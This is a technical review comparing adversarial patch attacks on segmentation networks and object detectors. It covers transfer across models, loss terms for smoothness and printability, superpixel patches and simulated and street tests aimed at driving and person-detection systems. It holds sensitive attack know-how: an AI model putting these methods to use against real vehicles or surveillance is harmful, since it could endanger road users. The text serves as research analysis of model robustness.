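Yuan and colleagues also wrote two attacks that target the attention weights of defended networks. On the defended SegFormer, these reached matches of 30.8% and 31.2%, compared with 39.1% for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. An attack designed for a particular defence should do at least as well as a general one, so the defence may be weaker than it appears from these figures.

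Losses aimed at attention gave little advantage on undefended networks either. Yuan and colleagues tested Lovisotto and colleagues' Attention-Fool, which attacks the attention scores directly. It reached a match of 55.2% on SegFormer and 80.9% on DeiT, while PGD, which doesn't target attention, reached 54.7% and 81.6%. Attacking the output labels was apparently enough to exploit attention in these networks without a special term in the loss.

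## Which added terms help a patch work on other models and in the physical world?

A patch that badly damages one network's output often barely affects another's. Shekhar and colleagues optimised a 200 × 200 patch for each of seven per-pixel classifiers, then tested every patch on all seven, always at the centre of the Cityscapes image. Each row of the table is a patch, each column is an attacked network, and the values are mIoU.

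| Patch | PIDNet-L | PIDNet-M | PIDNet-S | ICNet | BiSeNetV1 | BiSeNetV2 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.656 | 0.711 | 0.684 | 0.812 |
| PIDNet-L | **0.791** | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.656 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.810 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.898 | **0.732** | 0.863 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.811 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.898 | 0.862 | **0.779** | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.811 |
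| ICNet | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.865 | **0.620** | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.811 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.899 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.655 | **0.651** | 0.684 | 0.810 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.655 | 0.712 | **0.299** | 0.811 |
| SegFormer | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.714 | 0.686 | **0.449** |

In the 42 pairings where a patch was tested on a network it wasn't trained on, the patch never lowered mIoU by more than about 0.002 below the random-patch baseline, and in 16 it didn't lower it at all. With the PIDNet-S patch, PIDNet-L's mIoU was 0.898, compared with 0.900 with a random patch, although the two networks are versions of the same design.

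Nesti and colleagues measured more transfer between their own four networks. The next table shows how far mIoU on Cityscapes fell from the random-patch baseline. The patches were optimised over random changes of view (EOT), and their scores match those of the 200 × 400 patches.

| Patch | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | **0.17** | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BiSeNet | 0.05 | **0.32** | 0.09 | 0.04 |
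| DDRNet | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.12** | 0.06 |
| PSPNet | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | **0.50** |

Against DDRNet, the patches made for ICNet and BiSeNet were three quarters as effective as DDRNet's own. Shekhar and colleagues' weaker attack can't fully explain the difference from the first table, because their BiSeNetV2 patch was very strong on its own network and still didn't transfer. Patch size may matter, since Nesti and colleagues' patches have twice the area.

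The training procedures also differ. Shekhar and colleagues transform only the photograph, so the network always receives the optimised patch unchanged. Nesti and colleagues also transform the patch and penalise rough patterns. That may discourage details that only one network responds to, but no experiment isolates the effect. Some of the transfer may not be adversarial, because a bold, coherent pattern could disturb any network more than random noise does.

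Some attacks seem to transfer better between models with similar architectures. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which describes patches with switchable goals, reports success rates of 47% to 60% between two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, and 19% to 39% between either of them and the convolutional DeepLabV3. However, the three PIDNets show that a shared design is not enough for a patch to transfer.

*SegTrans* (2025) studies faint changes to the whole image. It suggests that attacks on per-pixel classifiers transfer poorly because the networks use the surrounding scene to correct mistakes about an object, and because the attacks depend too heavily on features of the network that produced them.

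### Training on two networks at once

An obvious way to help a patch work on other models is to optimise it on several networks. In OmniPatch, Aggarwal and colleagues use SegFormer, a transformer, and PIDNet-S, a convolutional network. They train the patch on SegFormer alone for ten passes, because they expect its attention mechanism to make the network easier to disrupt, and then on both networks for another ten.

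The first stage maximises

L₁ = [ (1 − γ) · Σ CE(still-correct) + γ · Σ CE(already-wrong) ] / number of pixels

where CE is the cross-entropy at one pixel. The stated aim is to favour still-correct pixels, which requires γ to be below ½. The list of settings gives γ = 0.7. If the program follows the printed formula, it does the opposite and gives an already-wrong pixel's cross-entropy 2.3 times the weight of a still-correct one's.

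In the second stage, the groups depend on how far the patch has shifted each prediction. Aggarwal and colleagues compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions for the clean and patched images. Pixels with an above-average shift form the group X, and the rest form Y. The loss is

L₂ = [ (1 − β) · Σ CE(X) + β · Σ CE(Y) ] / number of pixels, averaged over the two networks

With β = 0.3, a pixel in X counts 2.3 times as much as one in Y with the same cross-entropy. The rationale is that pixels with a large shift are the most promising for transfer. But these pixels are also likely to be near the patch, with many already misclassified, so the weighting partly brings back the imbalance that masked losses remove. In the published example images, the errors are centred on the patch for every network.

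Training on two networks causes a conflict when they need opposite changes. If raising a colour value by one unit would add 3 to SegFormer's loss and subtract 2 from PIDNet-S's, the sum is +1, and the step helps with one network at the other's expense. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore add an alignment term:

L_align = −cos(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the two networks' gradients with respect to the patch. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. Minimising the term moves the patch towards colours at which the same small change would fool both networks.

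Both stages use three further terms. One makes SegFormer's internal representation favour the patch over the true label, one breaks up the outlines of segmented regions, and one keeps the patch smooth. The published formula for the total loss adds all the terms, although the attacker wants to raise some and lower others, so anyone reimplementing it has to correct the signs.

The table compares OmniPatch with Shekhar and colleagues' PIDNet-S patch. All patches measure 200 × 200 pixels, and the figures are mIoU.

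| Network | Random patch | PIDNet-S patch, centre | OmniPatch, centre | OmniPatch, chosen site | Chosen site, no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S (used in training) | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.829 | 0.730 | 0.777 |
| SegFormer (used in training) | 0.743 | – | 0.731 | 0.678 | 0.681 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.739 | 0.766 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.753 | 0.787 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.663 |
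| BiSeNetV2 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.604 | 0.627 |

On PIDNet-L, OmniPatch lowers mIoU from 0.900 with a random patch to 0.753. The 16.3% drop that Aggarwal and colleagues report is relative, and the absolute drop is 0.147.

Most of that fall comes from where the patch is placed. The "chosen site" is an area where SegFormer's predictions are uncertain, in or next to pixels it labels "pole", the class with the highest average uncertainty. At the centre of the image, where Shekhar and colleagues put their patch, OmniPatch lowers PIDNet-L's score by only 0.045.

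Poles often carry signs and traffic lights, which are small classes that each count as much in mIoU as the road, so any patch that covers them might lower the score. The right control is a random patch at the same sites, but the random patch was probably at the centre, because its scores for four of the five convolutional networks are within 0.001 of the random-patch scores that Shekhar and colleagues measured there.

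The centre column gives the fairest comparison of training methods. On the four networks that neither attack used in training, OmniPatch's scores are 0.042 to 0.044 below those of the PIDNet-S patch, which barely transfers. The improvement extends to the two BiSeNets, which aren't in the same family as either training network.

At the chosen site, the unseen PIDNets' scores drop by 0.12 to 0.15 and the BiSeNets' by 0.06 to 0.08. Results on PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L may therefore overstate how well the patch would work on an unrelated network.

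The joint patch is also weaker on the networks used to train it. At the centre, PIDNet-S scores 0.829 with the joint patch and 0.779 with the patch made only for that network. The joint patch lowers SegFormer's score by only 0.012 there, compared with 0.36 for Shekhar and colleagues' SegFormer patch. The two drops aren't strictly comparable because Aggarwal and colleagues had to shrink the images for SegFormer, but the gap is very large for a method that starts by exploiting the transformer's weakness.

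Alignment lowers mIoU by a further 0.02 to 0.05 on every network except SegFormer, where it makes almost no difference. Grouping the pixels by Jensen-Shannon rather than Kullback-Leibler divergence gains 0.003 to 0.03. No published test removes the attention, boundary or smoothness term by itself, so their individual contributions are unknown.

Joint training is also used against object detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that were optimised on two detectors and also work on unseen ones, and reports that the effect persists when the patches are printed and photographed. Aggarwal and colleagues haven't yet tested OmniPatch outside digital images.

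### Smoothness and printable colours

Printing and photographing a patch blurs it. If neighbouring pixels alternate between black and white, a slight blur turns them all grey and the pattern disappears. Nesti and colleagues discourage such patterns with a smoothness term:

L_S = Σ [ (δ(i+1, j) − δ(i, j))² + (δ(i, j+1) − δ(i, j))² ]

where δ(i, j) is the colour at row i and column j of the patch. The attacker minimises this sum of squared differences between neighbours.

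Other attacks use total variation, which in one common form takes the square root of the bracket before summing. Without the root, the penalty favours gradual transitions, whereas total variation penalises a sharp edge between two flat areas no more than a gradual change. For example, a single jump from black to white adds 1 to either penalty. Spreading the change over ten equal steps lowers the squared version to 0.1 but leaves total variation at 1.

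A second term deals with colours that a printer can't reproduce. For a patch pixel p and a set C of printable colours, the non-printability score is

L_N(p) = Π ‖p − c‖, multiplied over all c in C

The score is zero when p matches any printable colour exactly. Because the score is a product of distances, it can also be close to zero when no colour matches. With 30 printable colours, each at a distance of 0.5, the score is about one billionth, so the term has almost no influence unless the attacker rescales its gradient.

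Nesti and colleagues normalise each term's gradient, then use weights of 1 for the adversarial loss, 0.1 for smoothness and 0 for non-printability. They found the smoothness term crucial for transfer to the real world and the non-printability score "not strictly needed". These are observations from practice, as the paper reports no comparison with and without either term.

### Surviving a change of scale

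A printed patch appears at many sizes as the camera moves, and each resizing mixes neighbouring colours. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building the patch from superpixels, which are irregular areas of uniform colour. A large area of one colour keeps that colour when the patch shrinks, except along its edges.

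At every step, an algorithm called SLIC assigns each pixel to the nearest cluster, using the distance

D = √( ω · dₛ² + d_c² )

where dₛ is the distance in position, d_c is the distance in colour, and ω sets the balance. Each pixel then takes the average colour of its cluster. If A records which pixel belongs to which cluster and Γ is a diagonal table of one over each cluster's size, the derivative of the clustered patch with respect to the original pixels is

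A Γ Aᵀ

This replaces each pixel's gradient with the average over its cluster. If four pixels in a cluster have gradients of 3, 1, −1 and 1, each receives 1. Fine detail cancels out, and only patterns at least as large as a cluster can grow. The cluster boundaries move as the patch changes, whereas earlier attacks fixed them before training.

Bagley and colleagues tested the method on YOLOv2, a detector that draws boxes around people, rather than on a per-pixel classifier. They measured average precision, which is 100 without a patch; lower values mean stronger attacks.

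| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random | 92.2 |
| Earlier patch by Thys and colleagues (2019) | 25.0 |
| Same method without the non-printability score | 44.6 |
| Clustered only after training | 30.6 |
| Superpixels, 4,000 clusters | 22.2 |
| Superpixels, 3,600 clusters | 16.3 |

The superpixel patches are the strongest even in this digital test. One likely reason is that the test resizes the patch to fit each person, which blurs fine detail. Both superpixel patches come from a search over many settings, so the comparison is biased in their favor if that search used the same test images. Adding total variation to the superpixel attack made a negligible difference in the digital test, perhaps because the clusters had already removed most of the roughness.

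For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, so they could change the patch without moving anything else. At distances of 2 to 9 metres, the superpixel patches generally suppressed detection more than the earlier patch. With real people, both kinds of patch failed under most changes of position and rotation. Bagley and colleagues did not report physical attacks on detectors other than YOLOv2 because those attacks worked too poorly.

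Nesti and colleagues also ran into the problem of scale when they kept a virtual billboard the same size and varied the number of pixels in its patch. Very coarse and very fine patches both did worse than those in between, because coarse patches leave the optimiser few colours to adjust and the camera can't resolve the pixels of very fine ones.

### From digital images to a real street

Nesti and colleagues tested how much of a patch's effect remains outside a digital image. In the CARLA driving simulator, they placed billboards at three locations and optimised 150 × 300 patches for each. They then attached the patches to the billboards, at a size of 3.75 × 7.5 metres, and captured new images from a car placed at random points nearby. The simulator determined the patch's angle, size and lighting in each image.

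They also tried a scene-specific attack, which uses the positions of the camera and billboard to calculate exactly how the patch will appear in each training image. This replaces EOT's random placement but keeps the random changes in brightness, contrast and noise.

The table gives the fall in mIoU from the random-patch baseline, averaged over the three locations for the simulator.

| Network | Cityscapes, no EOT | Cityscapes, EOT | Simulator, no EOT | Simulator, EOT | Simulator, scene-specific |
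|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| BiSeNet | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| DDRNet | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Patches without EOT were the strongest on digital images. On Cityscapes, they beat the EOT patches for all four networks and all three patch sizes. However, they had almost no effect in the simulator.

By the published mIoU, the scene-specific attack beat EOT in four of the nine combinations of network and location, tied in four and lost in one. That is less consistent than Nesti and colleagues suggest when they say it did better in almost all cases. The two largest gains were 0.05 for BiSeNet at the first location and 0.03 for DDRNet at the second.

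Patches barely transferred between networks in the simulator. None lowered another network's mIoU by more than 0.01, although some of the Cityscapes patches had lowered it by 0.09. EOT addresses only robustness to new views, which is a separate problem from robustness to new networks.

Nesti and colleagues tested a printed 1 m × 2 m poster on a street. They had no true labels for their own photographs, so they optimised the patch against ICNet's predictions for the unpatched images. The poster's effect didn't extend to distant parts of the scene, but it was adversarial, because a random poster of the same size changed no significant area of the output.

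The evidence from the street is limited mainly to example images from one network, which Nesti and colleagues considered the most robust of the four on Cityscapes. They published no mIoU for the street test. Cost also kept the poster smaller than many legal billboards. They conclude that the practical relevance of these attacks is doubtful, but a larger poster aimed at a weaker network could be considerably more effective.

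### Does robustness always cost strength?

Each added term can weaken the attack under the exact conditions of the digital test while making it work under more conditions. EOT does this on Cityscapes, and training on two networks does it on PIDNet-S. An added term can sometimes help even in a digital test, because optimisers rarely find the best patch and the test images usually differ from the training images, although restricting the patch cannot improve the best possible score on the original objective.

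Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of the smoothness term in an attack on a detector that finds cars in aerial images. They measured how much the patch reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present.

| Smoothness weight | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in confidence | 33% | 81% | 79% | 73% | 54% | 47% |

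A moderate weight more than doubled the patch's effect in digital tests, and only higher weights weakened it as expected. Woo and Lee shrink each image after pasting in the patch, which may again explain why fine patterns did badly.

Whether training under a wider range of conditions appears to weaken a patch can also depend on the measure used. Woo and Lee trained some patches with simulated rain, fog, snow and other weather. For all three patch layouts, these patches reduced the detector's confidence less than patches trained without weather, even on test images with weather effects, and Woo and Lee conclude that the weather effects don't help. But in the same table, detection accuracy is lower with the weather-trained patches in all six comparisons, so the added weather made the attack stronger by that measure.

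Woo and Lee also found that strips on the ground around a car worked better than a patch on its roof in digital tests, but worse outdoors. Digitally, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof patch by 73%. In the outdoor street test, the strips reduced it by 25% to 57% and the roof patch by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to small errors in position and changes of view, which alter where the strips lie in relation to the car, while a patch on the roof moves with it.
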